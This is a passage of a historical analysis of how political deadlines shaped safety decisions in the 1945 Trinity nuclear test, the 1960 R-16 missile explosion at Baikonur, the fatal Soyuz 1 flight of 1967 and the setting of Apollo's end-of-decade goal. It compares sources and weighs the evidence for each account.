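The schedule left little room for surprises. Los Alamos needed two sets of explosive blocks that week, one for the bomb and one for a trial implosion without plutonium, but had too few good blocks for both. George Kistiakowsky, the head of the explosives division, spent most of a night opening up air pockets in faulty blocks with a dental drill and filling them with molten explosive. On 14 July, the trial implosion seemed to show that the bomb would fail. The physicist Hans Bethe rechecked the data within hours and concluded that the bomb would probably work. If he had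 confirmed the bad result, Groves would have had less than two days to choose between firing a likely dud and missing his deadline.

### The night of 15 July

Groves had set the explosion for 4 a.m., when few people would be awake to see it. A thunderstorm arrived the evening before. The chemist Donald Hornig sat alone on top of the 100-foot tower, guarding the bomb, and finished connecting it to the live firing unit. He worried about lightning. Carr thinks the tower's grounding made an accidental explosion almost impossible, but in May a stray electrical signal had set off a rehearsal with conventional explosives a quarter of a second early. The arming party stayed at the foot of the tower until nearly 5 a.m., partly because they feared sabotage.

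Rain was the more serious danger, because it could wash radioactive dust out of the cloud and concentrate it on the people living below. Firing at four in the storm would have badly contaminated the surrounding area. Postponing to another day would have left Truman without an answer. Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, instead waited for the storm to pass. This kept the date and most of the protection against rain, but it gave up some secrecy because more people would be awake to see the flash.

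At about 4:45 Hubbard predicted that conditions at 5:30 would be "possible but not ideal", with light and variable winds at altitude. Oppenheimer, Bainbridge, Hubbard and Groves's deputy, Thomas Farrell, had to make the decision, and any one of them could stop the test. They gave final approval at 5:10, and the bomb exploded just before 5:30. Moore-Brabazon had wanted someone to have this kind of veto over R101. It is hard to know how freely Hubbard could have used his. Groves already doubted Hubbard's ability, had sent another forecaster to advise, and had ruled out postponing the test to another day. But the pressure did not force them to test at the scheduled hour, though it might have if the politicians had cared about the exact time as well as the day.

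### What they knew about fallout

Nobody had exploded a nuclear bomb before, but the project's doctors and physicists knew it would produce fallout. On 7 May they had blown up about 100 tons of TNT threaded with dissolved radioactive material. Louis Hempelmann, who was in charge of radiation safety, estimated that 98 percent of the material rose into the sky, much more than anyone had predicted. About three weeks before Trinity, Oppenheimer wrote that no community would receive a lethal or serious dose, even under "the most extreme assumptions".

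The army prepared for the possibility that he was wrong. It assembled 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles, rations and 500 gallons of drinking water, and the base camp had room for 450 people. Officials also wrote a false press release in advance, blaming a 24-hour evacuation on an explosion of gas shells. They intended to tell the residents nothing beforehand, for reasons of secrecy that would have applied on any date.

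On 14 July the doctors set an upper dose limit of 75 roentgens over two weeks. The roentgen was then the standard unit of radiation, and an American nuclear worker is now allowed about five a year. The doctors also raised their evacuation threshold, which they called the "upper safe limit", to a peak of 15 roentgens an hour. Five hours at that level would have reached the two-week limit, though fallout weakens quickly. They raised this threshold two days before the test, but did not connect the change with the schedule in their notes.

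The army evacuated nobody, but his monitors' findings alarmed Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor. He told Groves on 21 July that the dust had potentially been a very serious hazard across a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long, and that the site was too small for another test of this size except under very special conditions. His report is useful evidence because he wrote it before anyone could know how the dust would affect people's health.

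Cahoon and colleagues (2020), in *Projected Cancer Risks to Residents of New Mexico from Exposure to Trinity Radioactive Fallout*, combined reconstructed doses with known cancer risks to project 80 to 530 extra thyroid cancers and 210 to 460 extra cases of other solid cancers among some 581,000 residents between 1945 and 2034. These other solid cancers would add a fraction of one percent to the cases expected anyway, so nobody can identify the individuals concerned. The projection covers the test as a whole and does not show how many of these people would have escaped cancer if Groves had waited for better weather.

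### Two to five days later

The war alone could explain why Groves wanted the earliest date his scientists could meet, which on 30 June was 16 July. But the harm from delaying the test in wartime grew with each day, like the weekly penalty in the rocket example, so a two-day delay would have lost two days and no particular day was special. Potsdam added a penalty for missing the start of Truman's talks with Stalin, which better explains why Groves refused to let the 16th pass.

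If the test had been held on one of Hubbard's dates, Truman would have gone through between one and four days of talks without knowing whether the bomb worked, which might have made him more cautious with Stalin. But the conference lasted until 2 August, and the Allies issued their ultimatum on 26 July, so even a test on the 21st would have given them the result five days before the ultimatum. The test was necessary for the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki but not for the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and a test on the 21st would still have come 19 days before Nagasaki. Delaying the test by a few days would probably not have prolonged the war if the test succeeded, but it might have if the test failed, because the scientists would have had less time for repairs. On 14 July they had good reason to fear a failure.

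The benefit of waiting is also uncertain. With dry weather and steadier winds, the scientists could have fired in the dark and had more control over where the cloud went. They could not have prevented the fallout, because a bomb of that power on a 100-foot tower would have drawn up hundreds of tons of earth on any day. The date mainly affected who was under the cloud. Choosing Hubbard's dates would also have been much easier at the start of July than on the night of the 15th, when the bomb was already wired on its tower in the rain and Groves would have had to leave it there or order his men to take it down.

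## Case records: the R-16 missile explosion of October 1960

On the evening of 23 October 1960, an R-16 missile stood on the pad at the Soviet test range at Tyuratam, now called Baikonur, with more than 120 tons of corrosive, poisonous propellant in its tanks. It had developed several faults, and the engineers had no procedure for emptying it, which was a worse version of the problem Groves would have faced with a wired bomb on its tower. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who was in charge, had them repair it where it stood. The next evening an engine ignited and the missile exploded, killing Nedelin and roughly a hundred other people.

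The Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the Soviet press published nothing about the explosion until 1989. Most of what outsiders know comes from documents released in the 1990s and from accounts veterans wrote decades later. The veterans contradict each other on several points relevant to this report.

### Why the first launch came early

The R-16 was an intercontinental missile designed by Mikhail Yangel's bureau. The Soviet Union already had one such missile, Sergei Korolev's R-7, but it took more than 20 hours to prepare for launch, and *Disaster at the Cosmodrome* (Oberg, 1990) reports that the army only ever deployed four. Shortly before the R-16's launch date, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the United Nations that his country was turning out strategic rockets "like sausages from a machine". *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000) points out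 that this was clearly untrue of intercontinental missiles.

Nedelin commanded the Strategic Missile Forces, which would receive the R-16. He and Yangel hoped to present Khrushchev with a successful first launch for 7 November, the anniversary of the 1917 Revolution, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. The rocket designer Boris Chertok wrote in his memoir *Rockets and People* that Nedelin had brought the target forward from July 1961, a claim repeated in Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010). This would have cut eight months from the schedule. Chertok worked for Korolev, Yangel's main rival, so he may have judged the R-16 team's conduct harshly.

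A State Commission, the temporary Soviet body of officials and designers that approved and oversaw a test or launch, had to decide when the missile was ready. Nedelin chaired it and Yangel was one of his deputies, so the two men who most wanted an anniversary launch led the body that could have refused one. On 3 October, a week after testing began at the range, the commission chose 23 October for the launch, which left a margin of 15 days before the holiday.

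Yangel had sent the missile to the range with many technical problems unsolved. According to a Baikonur veteran's account published by Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, specialists tested it from morning until late at night and factory workers modified it overnight. The pace resembled storming, the Soviet habit of rushing output at the end of a plan period. Nedelin reported to Khrushchev every day.

Some of the problems began earlier. Lorenzo von Matterhorn, in *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, a forum post that draws heavily on Chertok, explains that feuds among the designers kept Yangel from hiring Nikolai Pilyugin, who had built most of the major Soviet guidance systems. Yangel instead used Boris Konoplev, a gifted but unsystematic radio engineer, whose control system had received little testing before it was installed in the missile. Yangel also did without a practice model, so the launch crew had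 never fuelled an R-16 before they fuelled the real one.

### Propellants, membranes and the sequencing switch

The R-16 burned a fuel called UDMH with an oxidiser based on nitric acid. The two ignite on contact, so the engine needs no spark and starts as soon as its valves let them mix. The army wanted them because, unlike the R-7's liquid oxygen, they can be stored at ordinary temperatures. But they eat away at the seals in pumps and valves. The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* puts the time an R-16 could stand fuelled at a few days.

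Membranes blocked the pipes between the R-16's tanks and engines until small explosive charges burst them shortly before launch, letting the propellant through. Each membrane worked only once, so nobody could test it beforehand, and no instrument showed whether it had burst. To find out, technicians climbed into the missile and listened for the gurgle of liquid. They didn't wear gas masks, because masks would have muffled the sound. Chertok thought that Yangel and the military inspectors "committed a fundamental error" in clearing the missile for flight when they already knew the mechanism was unreliable.

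The other important part was a sequencing switch, which stepped through a series of positions and sent a command at each one. One position opened a valve that started the second-stage engine, as a backup to the main ignition system. After a ground test, somebody had to return the switch to zero, and on the way it passed through that position. This was harmless if the missile's batteries were off or the membranes were still holding back the propellant.

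### The faults of 23 October

Safety rules required everyone without an essential job to leave before fuelling. Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 others stayed. General Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the range, and the officer directing the tests did not feel able to enforce the rule against their commander. At about this time the crew found propellant leaking at 142 to 145 drops a minute, or less than half a litre an hour. The managers judged the leak acceptable if contained, and posted men from a chemical unit to contain it.

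At 18:00, an hour before the planned launch, the crew sent the command to burst the oxidiser membranes in the second stage. Because of a fault in the control panel, the fuel membranes in the first stage burst instead. Soon afterwards, explosive charges on the valves of a first-stage engine went off without a command, and a power distribution unit in the missile failed. The crew later found that insulation inside the unit had melted and caused a short circuit.

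Fuel was now touching parts of the missile that it should have reached only just before flight. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the missile could stay fuelled in this condition for no more than two days. The Kyiv Polytechnic Institute account gives a limit of 24 hours, after which a fuelled R-16's seals might fail.

Lieutenant Colonel S. D. Titov recommended draining the missile, neutralising it and sending it back to the factory. According to Chertok, nobody supported him, though Gerchik later said that his own team had proposed the same thing. Nedelin refused. "We'll modify the missile on the launch pad," he reportedly said. "The nation is waiting for us!" Other witnesses remembered him yelling that a nuclear war would allow no time for draining missiles. Emptying the tanks without a procedure would also have been dangerous, so the refusal was less reckless than it sounds. But Nedelin could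 have ordered the repairs and still sent most of the onlookers away. Titov was at the pad the next day, and he is on the official list of the injured.

Sources disagree about how long people worked that night. Siddiqi writes that repairs continued through the night with the missile fully fuelled, and Lorenzo von Matterhorn writes that the crew had worked for 72 hours straight by the time of the launch. But RussianSpaceWeb reports that the managers stopped for the night and resumed in the morning. If RussianSpaceWeb is right, exhaustion probably explains less of what followed.

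### How the engine lit

On 24 October the commission heard that the control panel had burst the wrong membranes because of flaws in its design and manufacture. The engineers no longer trusted the panel, so they burst the second-stage membranes by hand, using separate batteries, about an hour before the explosion. This left a single valve between the propellants and the second-stage combustion chamber.

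The sequencing switch was still in the position where earlier tests had left it. In the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute account, the commission decided that afternoon to reset it half an hour before launch, but overlooked that the crew would already have connected the onboard batteries an hour before launch. In RussianSpaceWeb's version, people in the command bunker noticed the wrong setting only after the batteries were on. The batteries may have been turned on earlier than usual because somebody was worried about how they would work in the cold. The first version describes a planning error that one careful reading of the checklist could have caught. The second is more consistent with haste, since it describes a slip made while people were doing several jobs at once. In either case a wiring diagram would have helped, but by one account the engineer carrying the only copy could not get past the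 guards.

The State Commission had a viewing terrace 800 metres away. When the crew announced another 30-minute delay, Nedelin had himself driven to the pad to find out what was going on, and his subordinates followed. He sat on a chair 15 to 20 metres from the missile. General A. I. Sokolov suggested that he move back, and Nedelin called him a coward. Sokolov left for Moscow, which almost certainly saved his life.

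At 18:45 about 250 people were near the missile. A witness in the bunker overheard someone ask whether to move the switch to zero, and someone else tell him to go ahead. The batteries were on and the membranes had burst, so the second-stage engine started when the switch passed through the ignition position. Its flame burned into the full tanks of the first stage, producing a fireball up to 120 metres across. People who ran were caught at the perimeter fence or stuck in fresh tar that the heat had melted. Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette with several colleagues, two of whom were hoping to talk him into another postponement.

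### The number of dead

The range command's list of 27 and 28 October gives 74 dead and 49 injured. RussianSpaceWeb adds 16 of the injured who died within months and two soldiers whose bodies searchers later found outside the perimeter, for a total of 92. The Russian Ministry of Emergency Situations' *День, когда не стартуют ракеты на Байконуре* (2024) gives the official figure as 78 and Chertok's as 126. Siddiqi also uses 126 and notes that other reports range from 92 to 165. The title of the ministry's account refers to the custom of not launching rockets from Baikonur on 24 October.

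The official 78 is four more than the 74 on the October list, so the gap between 78 and 92 seems to come mainly from how many hospital deaths each count includes. When Oberg visited the memorial in 1990, he counted 54 names, and his guide guessed that about 40 more of the dead were buried in their home towns. That makes about 94, close to 92 but hardly independent proof of it. The 92 is the easiest figure to check because most of it comes from a list of names.

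### What the inquiry found

Khrushchev sent a commission of experts with Leonid Brezhnev, later the Soviet leader, and they reached the pad the next morning. Brezhnev told the staff that the commission would punish nobody, because the guilty had already been punished. Its final report found that the managers had been overconfident in the missile's safety and had made decisions without thorough analysis. The direct cause was a control system flaw, undetected in earlier tests, that let the ignition valve open out of sequence. Siddiqi describes the flaw as a missing circuit that should have blocked stray commands from reaching the second stage. The commission also found that the crew could have avoided the fire by resetting the switch before connecting the batteries.

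The published conclusions do not mention the anniversary or Nedelin's conduct, but this is weak evidence that neither mattered. The commission's members included Dmitriy Ustinov and Konstantin Rudnev, who oversaw the missile industry, and they were reporting to Khrushchev, whose impatience was in question. They also don't seem to have thought that haste was the problem. They recommended more tests of the control system and a review of the launch sequence, but they also recommended repairing the pad within 10 to 15 days and resuming test launches in November. The next R-16 did not fly until 2 February 1961.

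### How much the anniversary mattered

On the night of 23 October the anniversary was still 15 days away, and the nearest deadline came from the missile itself. Nedelin does not mention the holiday in any of the remarks witnesses attribute to him. But the anniversary may still have influenced the decision.

On 23 October the anniversary was 15 days away, which left time for a few days of repairs but not for replacing the missile. By the estimate in the veteran's account from Kyiv, preparing a second missile would have taken at least a month, so draining the first one that day would have delayed the next attempt until late November, after the holiday. If Nedelin still cared about the anniversary, he therefore had to decide that night whether to give up on meeting it.

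The missile's own deadline existed only because of earlier choices. By contrast, Jupiter would have moved out of position for Galileo and Ulysses whatever NASA had promised. The R-16's seals were in danger because the commission had fuelled a missile that was not ready, and its faulty panel had then burst the wrong membranes. A political date can create a physical deadline by leading people to take a step they cannot undo, after which the engineers have sound technical reasons to hurry.

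The physical time limit does not fully explain the last hour. If the limit was two days from when the membranes burst, the crew still had most of a day at 18:45 on the 24th, enough to clear the pad and repeat the checklist. If it was 24 hours from fuelling, it had already passed, and the commission had chosen to ignore it.

Keeping to the original target of July 1961 might have prevented the explosion. Eight more months would have left time for a full rehearsal with the batteries on and the tanks empty, which would probably have shown the valve opening when the switch moved, though time alone would not have added the missing circuit. The July target may have been generous, since the R-16 first flew in February 1961 even after the programme had lost many of its engineers, so a launch somewhat before July would not necessarily have been reckless.

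The anniversary explains the explosion better than it explains the number of deaths. By Lorenzo von Matterhorn's count, only about 100 of the 250 people near the missile were working on it, and the rest had come to watch. Yevgeniy Ostashev, who ran the tests of Korolev's R-7, was there to get Nedelin's signature on paperwork for a different launch pad, and he died. No deadline required him or the spectators to be there. People stayed because the highest-ranking officer present was sitting beside the missile, and nobody below him would order him or anyone else to leave.

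Other pressures would have existed without the holiday. The Kremlin telephoned Nedelin at least twice on the 24th to ask when the missile would fly. Korolev was developing a competing missile, the R-9, and Yangel's side wanted to outdo him. Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015), in *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster*, propose that the main cause was a flawed system of safety management rooted in Soviet culture and politics. This would explain the ignored evacuation rule and the unreliable membranes, neither of which depended on the date. On 24 October 1963, again two weeks before the anniversary, a fire in an R-9 silo at Baikonur killed eight more people. The Kyiv account attributes that fire to a build-up of oxygen and mentions no deadline.

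A plausible deadline misled Oberg for years. Two Soviet Mars probes had failed at launch on 10 and 14 October 1960, and he believed that the rocket that exploded was a third, which Nedelin was rushing to launch before the planets moved out of position. This explained the hurry well, but the ships that tracked the Mars probes had headed home before the explosion, and the pad those probes used was back in use five weeks after it. The first Soviet article on the disaster, in 1989, identified the rocket as a military missile, which could have flown in any month of the year.

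Missing the anniversary might also have harmed Nedelin less than he feared. On 11 October the Party leadership had approved a first human spaceflight for December 1960, calling it a task of great importance. The explosion delayed that programme too, and by November its managers were asking for two more test flights without a crew. The leadership agreed almost at once, although this meant nobody would fly before late February.

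## Case records: Soyuz 1 and the holidays of 1967

On 23 April 1967, the Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1, the first crewed Soyuz spacecraft, from the test range where the R-16 had exploded six and a half years earlier. It carried one cosmonaut, Vladimir Komarov, and crashed near the city of Orsk about 27 hours after launch because its parachutes failed. Komarov was the first person to die during a spaceflight. The effect of the date is harder to judge here than in the R-16 case, because the R-16 crew knew they were repairing a damaged missile, while nobody who objected to the Soyuz launch had thought of the parachutes.

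### What the engineers knew

Sergei Korolev's design bureau built Soyuz, and his deputy Vasily Mishin ran the bureau after Korolev died in 1966. Asif Siddiqi, in The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, describes three attempts to test the ship without a crew. In November 1966 the first ship failed to point itself correctly for re-entry and blew up. In December an explosion after an aborted launch destroyed the pad. In February 1967 the third ship returned with a hole in its heat shield, and searchers recovered the ship from the bottom of a lake.

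The Soviet Union had not flown a cosmonaut since March 1965, and NASA had flown ten Gemini missions in those two years. Mishin's bureau planned to catch up with a double flight. Komarov would launch alone, and three cosmonauts would follow in a second Soyuz the next day. After the ships docked, two of the three would cross to Komarov's in spacesuits. No Soviet crew had docked a spacecraft before. Engineers had drawn up the plan in 1965, so it predated the celebrations of 1967, as Siddiqi pointed out in a reply printed in Gizmodo's *What really happened to cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov*.

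### Which holiday mattered

Almost any launch that spring would have fallen near some Soviet occasion, so the timing alone is weak evidence of a political deadline. Cosmonautics Day was on 12 April, Lenin's birthday on 22 April and May Day on 1 May. On 24 April the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was at a conference of communist parties in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia. The fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution was on 7 November.

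The anniversary attracted most of the publicity. Moscow had hinted for months at space feats to celebrate it, according to Time's *Death of a Cosmonaut*, and Komarov dedicated his flight to it at a press conference the day before launch. But the anniversary was more than six months away, and the bureau had made its three test launches between November and February, so it probably had time for another uncrewed flight and a crewed one before then.

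A deadline in late April or early May explains the decision better. Anatoly Zak, in RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-1 flight planning*, reports that Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the space programme for the Party, personally pressed Mishin to fly on the eve of the Karlovy Vary meeting. Zak attributes this to "at least one Russian source", so it is not well established. Siddiqi thinks the officials aimed roughly at May Day. On 14 April they expected the first launch on the 24th or 25th, but on 20 April they set it for the 23rd, which put the docking on a day when Brezhnev would be with the other leaders at the meeting. They may have chosen the earlier date only because preparations had gone faster than expected.

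A holiday could also influence what kind of flight Soviet officials chose. Siddiqi notes that an automated test would have impressed almost no one on May Day.

### How the objectors lost

After the February flight, two of Mishin's deputies asked the designers of each system whether Soyuz was ready for a crew. Most said it was. Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief, objected that the bureau had not tested the improved heat shield enough. Zak thinks Prudnikov was the only dissenter at the decisive meeting, which probably took place on 14 February.

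On 25 March the commission that managed the defence industry asked whether the equipment would work smoothly. General Nikolai Kamanin, who was in charge of cosmonaut training, replied that "we have full confidence" in the flight. Three weeks later, eight days before the launch, he wrote in his diary that he was "not fully confident" it would succeed, but that there were "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object". He seems to have felt that an objector had to prove the ship unsafe, even after three failed tests.

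The State Commission met at the launch site on 14 April. According to The Space Review, the technical heads reported at least 101 anomalies in the two ships, including faults in the telemetry, communications and orientation systems. RussianSpaceWeb's *Preparing Soyuz-1 mission*, which draws on Mishin's notes, gives 29 open issues on Komarov's ship and 20 on the other. The figure of 101 may include problems engineers had already fixed.

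Anatoly Kirillov, who led the launch personnel, told the same meeting that testing had revealed hundreds of issues and that the ships were still "undercooked". Mishin flew into a rage and said he would teach Kirillov how to work. Kirillov later complained that if anything went wrong, Mishin could hide behind his academic rank, but he himself would be declared unfit for service. The commission cleared both ships for fuelling, a step it could not reverse.

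Ustinov also telephoned Mishin that day with worries of his own and asked him to call Brezhnev, which Mishin apparently did to get Brezhnev's personal blessing. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Final decision to launch Soyuz-1*, every official confirmed on 20 April that his system was ready, and Kirillov reported again, this time without reservations. Perhaps six days of work had satisfied him, or he was unwilling to object again after Mishin's outburst. General Aleksandr Mrykin, a senior official at the main space research institute, also objected at some stage. Siddiqi writes that majority votes at various meetings overruled all three men.

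### The 203 faults and Gagarin's memo

A more dramatic and much better known version of these events comes from *Starman*, a biography of Yuri Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony that was reissued in 2011. In their account, Gagarin, the first man in space and Komarov's backup, worked with engineers who found 203 structural problems in Soyuz 1. He argued for postponement in a ten-page memo, which he gave to Venyamin Russayev, a friend in the KGB. Nobody dared to send it to Brezhnev, and everyone who saw it suffered for it. Komarov expected to die but would not withdraw, because Gagarin would have had to replace him.

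Robert Krulwich of the American broadcaster NPR retold the story online in 2011, then published a second article after historians protested. *Starman* (Wee, 2012), a blog post named after the book, reproduces much of both articles. Krulwich's critics doubted that the memo existed, because neither memoirs nor official accounts mention it. In *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* (Wolchover, 2011), the space historian Robert Pearlman objects that all the new claims came from Russayev, whose reliability nobody had checked.

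Other parts of the book conflict with better evidence. Doran and Bizony write that Komarov cursed the people who had sent him up, but he is calm in the recordings, and his last reports include "I feel excellent". They also write that Gagarin demanded a spacesuit on launch day, although Komarov did not wear one. Bizony, writing in SpaceNews, admitted that the book contained mistakes but defended Russayev as "a decent and reliable source" who had told his story on camera for the BBC in 1997.

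The figure of 203 faults could be right, since Kirillov spoke of hundreds of issues. But a count of faults, like a count of waivers, is a poor measure of the danger. The memo matters more because, if it existed, officials suppressed a detailed written warning. However, Mishin's deputy Boris Chertok recalled that Gagarin was impatient for crewed flights to begin, which fits poorly with the memo. Unless there is better evidence for the memo than Russayev's word, the only known objections are those of Prudnikov, Mrykin and Kirillov.

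### Why the parachutes failed

When Soyuz 1 reached orbit, one of its two solar panels did not open, and a sensor it needed for pointing itself fogged up. Four days before launch, Mishin had listed a solar panel failure among the grounds for cancelling the second launch, and officials did cancel it. Two of the three cosmonauts due to fly on it were bitterly disappointed and accused the State Commission of "excessive caution and indecisiveness".

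The automatic system then failed to line the ship up for re-entry. Komarov did it by hand, a procedure he had never practised, using the Earth's horizon in daylight and the ship's gyroscopes in the dark. He fired the engine for the full 146 seconds and came down through the atmosphere safely.

At about 9.5 kilometres, the capsule was supposed to throw off the lid of its parachute container. A small braking parachute would come out, slow the capsule for 17 seconds and then pull out the 1,000-square-metre main parachute. On Soyuz 1 the braking parachute opened, but the main one stayed in its container. The capsule detected that it was falling too fast and released the backup, which tangled with the still-trailing braking parachute and never filled. The capsule hit the ground at about 40 metres per second, or 144 kilometres an hour.

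The official inquiry blamed air pressure for trapping the main parachute in its container, a tightly packed cylinder surrounded by cabin air at sea-level pressure. When the lid came off, the inside of the container was exposed to air at less than a third of that pressure. The difference, roughly seven tonnes per square metre, squeezed the walls inward, and they gripped the parachute too tightly for the braking parachute to pull it out.

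None of the uncrewed flights could have revealed this fault. The first ship blew up before re-entry, and the second never left the ground. The third came down with a hole in its base that had let the cabin air out, so there was no cabin pressure to squeeze the container. Engineers had also tested the parachutes in at least four drops from aircraft. None jammed, which the investigators attributed to chance.

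Chertok later published a different explanation, which had circulated among engineers for years. Workers baked the capsules in an autoclave, a pressurised oven, to harden the resin in their heat protection. The early capsules went in without their parachute containers because the containers were behind schedule. By the time of Soyuz 1 the containers were ready, but their covers were not. Chertok thought that resin had got past temporary covers and left the containers' inside walls rough and sticky. The capsules used in the drop tests had only imitation insulation and never went into the autoclave, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

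If Chertok was right, hurry may have caused the fault directly, because workers could have waited for the proper covers. But the evidence for his theory is thin. RussianSpaceWeb's *Investigation into the Soyuz-1 accident* reports that Konstantin Feoktistov, a leading Soyuz designer, found no support for it in the production documents and doubted that both the factory's inspectors and the military's would have missed the problem. Some factory workers insisted that the covers had been in place. The official remedies do not settle the question. The inquiry recommended a larger, conical container, which would reduce the squeezing, and polished inside walls, which would help under either explanation. New production rules later required workers to remove the containers before baking. Mishin believed for years that somebody had packed the parachute badly, a theory the investigators considered and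 dropped.

The second ship had the same container and had gone through the same production process, so its crew would probably have died too. Siddiqi thinks all four cosmonauts would "most certainly" have been killed. Chertok's theory supports that conclusion fairly well, but the official theory supports it less. If the drop tests reproduced the pressure difference and each descent had an even chance of jamming, four clean drops in a row would happen only one time in 16. With a one-in-five chance of jamming, they would happen about 41 percent of the time, which is more believable, and the second crew would then have had a good chance of landing. However, the parachutes failed twice more in tests after the accident.

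### Pressure from above and impatience below

Siddiqi accepts a parachute fault as the immediate cause of the crash but gives three deeper causes: the long gap since the last crewed flight, the anniversaries of 1967, and a system that discouraged dissent, which he thinks was perhaps the most important. Mishin, however, said in a 1990 interview that officials had always hurried him and his staff, but that deadlines had "nothing to do with" any errors, because no supervisor would have approved a system he was not certain of.

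Mishin was defending his deputies and himself, and his treatment of Kirillov suggests that he did not welcome doubts. He may still have been right about the parachutes. They had worked properly in four drops, and nobody seems to have pushed their designer, Fedor Tkachev, to approve something he distrusted. But Mishin's argument covers only the separate systems, while Kamanin was uneasy about the whole ship, for which no supervisor was responsible.

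Zak's evidence casts some doubt on the claim that politicians forced unwilling cosmonauts to fly. Mishin's notes of a meeting on 17 January record that Komarov himself insisted on moving quickly to crewed flights. Zak found it difficult to corroborate a story that Ustinov threatened to strip Komarov of his decorations and rank if he refused to fly. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* adds that Komarov and his colleagues had been through the first Soviet space programme, in which cosmonauts took tremendous risks and came home safely.

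This is good evidence that Komarov was willing to fly, though the January meeting was before the third test ship came back with a hole in it. He also depended on what the engineers told him. On the day before launch, Kirillov, Feoktistov and the launch staff assured him and the other cosmonauts that the hardware was reliable.

The cosmonauts' side also had a professional reason to be impatient. Designers were arguing over how much a pilot should control, and Kamanin noted with satisfaction that the faults in the uncrewed ships were evidence that a person was needed on board. A failed test could become an argument for sending a crew sooner. Komarov's landing partly proved Kamanin right, since the automatic system could not have brought the ship down that morning.

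### Would another test have saved Komarov?

An uncrewed flight might not have revealed the parachute problem, although a review of Chertok's memoirs by Fourmilab (2012) says it would have, and calls Komarov a victim of "go fever". On the official explanation, the pressure could have acted on the container only if the test ship's cabin was intact, and even then the ship might have landed safely. With a one-in-five chance of a jam, a single flight would probably have missed the fault, and its success would have made everyone trust the parachutes more. On Chertok's explanation, a flight would almost certainly have exposed the fault if it used one of the two ships built for April, but not if it used an older capsule.

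The test might also have revealed nothing about the parachutes. If the engineers had launched Soyuz 1 itself without Komarov, the same panel and sensor would probably have failed, and with nobody on board to point the ship by hand, they might have lost it in orbit. But a fourth failure in a row would have made it very hard to send a crew next, so Komarov would probably have lived at least until the ship had completed a test without trouble.

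Postponing the crewed launch until June would have helped Komarov much less than another test flight. The objectors were worried about the heat shield and the general state of the ships, and engineers would probably have spent the two extra months on those problems. The State Commission accepted the hazard of launching a cosmonaut in a type of ship that had never completed a flight and landing undamaged, and only another flight could have reduced that hazard.

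The spring dates left no room for that test flight, but the gap in crewed flights since 1965 would have been a reason to skip it in any month. Korolev took a similar gamble in March 1965, when he launched the first spacewalker without a fully successful test beforehand, and the crew survived. His successors may have learned that they could do without a clean test. May Day and Karlovy Vary probably made it harder to ask for two or three more months, though no surviving order or minute proves it. With that time, the bureau might have put a crew in orbit before the November anniversary. The anniversary passed without one, and no Soviet cosmonaut flew again until October 1968.

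## Programme records: Kennedy's end-of-decade goal and the safety of Apollo

Three months before Komarov's death, a fire killed three American astronauts during a rehearsal for the first crewed flight of Apollo, NASA's programme to land people on the Moon. *Excerpt from the 'Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs'* (Kennedy, 1961) records the speech of 25 May 1961 in which President John F. Kennedy set Apollo's deadline, asking the country to land a man on the Moon and return him safely "before this decade is out". NASA did so in July 1969, with five months to spare. Its managers had cited the deadline in some of the programme's riskiest decisions and some of its most sensible ones.

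### How the date was chosen

In February 1961 a NASA working group thought a Moon landing would be possible between 1968 and 1971. On 14 April, two days after Yuri Gagarin's flight, Congressman David King told a hearing that the Russians meant to land by 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of their Revolution, and asked whether the United States could match them. Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager, replied that NASA planned to land in 1969 or 1970, but that with far more money 1967 "may very well be achievable".

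A few days before Kennedy's speech, NASA received a draft that promised a Moon landing in 1967. Seamans (2005), in *Project Apollo*, recalls that James Webb, NASA's head, telephoned the speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, and asked for a less daring commitment. They agreed on "within the decade". American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position* says the change gave the agency two more years to solve problems. It also cites evidence, from an interview with Seamans, that the 1967 date came from the Soviet anniversary. If so, Kennedy nearly set Apollo's deadline to match a Soviet plan that did not exist, because the Soviet leadership had still not approved a Moon landing in 1963.

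NASA's internal target was earlier than Kennedy's public end-of-decade goal. The *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, from November 1962, records Webb telling Kennedy that the target was late 1967 or early 1968, which left "some leeway within the decade". Webb's deputy, Hugh Dryden, did not want to promise 1967 in public because NASA had expected its first crewed programme, Mercury, to take 18 to 24 months, and it took 39. But Dryden also said that you schedule the work "as tight as you can" to keep the pressure on.

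Apollo therefore had a public deadline with about two years of schedule margin and an internal one with almost none. NASA's managers had chosen how much of the margin to show their staff, and the engineers worked to the internal deadline. Haste in 1966 therefore does not prove that Kennedy's deadline was too early.

### How free NASA was to miss it

No law or planetary alignment required a landing by the end of the decade, and Kennedy at first wanted one sooner. Brainerd Holmes, who ran the crewed programme, told him that a little over $400 million more would bring the landing forward from October to May 1967. Webb doubted that the money would save much time, and Kennedy did not add it. Webb had already warned Kennedy that a target of late 1966 would need "a crash, high-risk effort", according to Logsdon's documentary history *Project Apollo*.

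Kennedy told the November meeting that he was "not that interested in space" and wanted to beat the Soviet Union. He was also looking for a way out of the race. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, by Dwayne Day, Kennedy suggested a joint mission to Nikita Khrushchev ten days after announcing the goal, and proposed it again at the United Nations in September 1963. In November 1963, his budget office drafted a paper on whether the government should back off from the landing. Vannevar Bush, who had led American science during the Second World War, had urged Webb to remove all dates from the plan.

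The deadline was therefore more flexible while Kennedy was alive than it later seemed. He could have released NASA from the pledge, and might have done so if Khrushchev had accepted a joint flight. After Kennedy's assassination, Logsdon writes, there was no longer any chance of backing off, because the programme had become a memorial to him.

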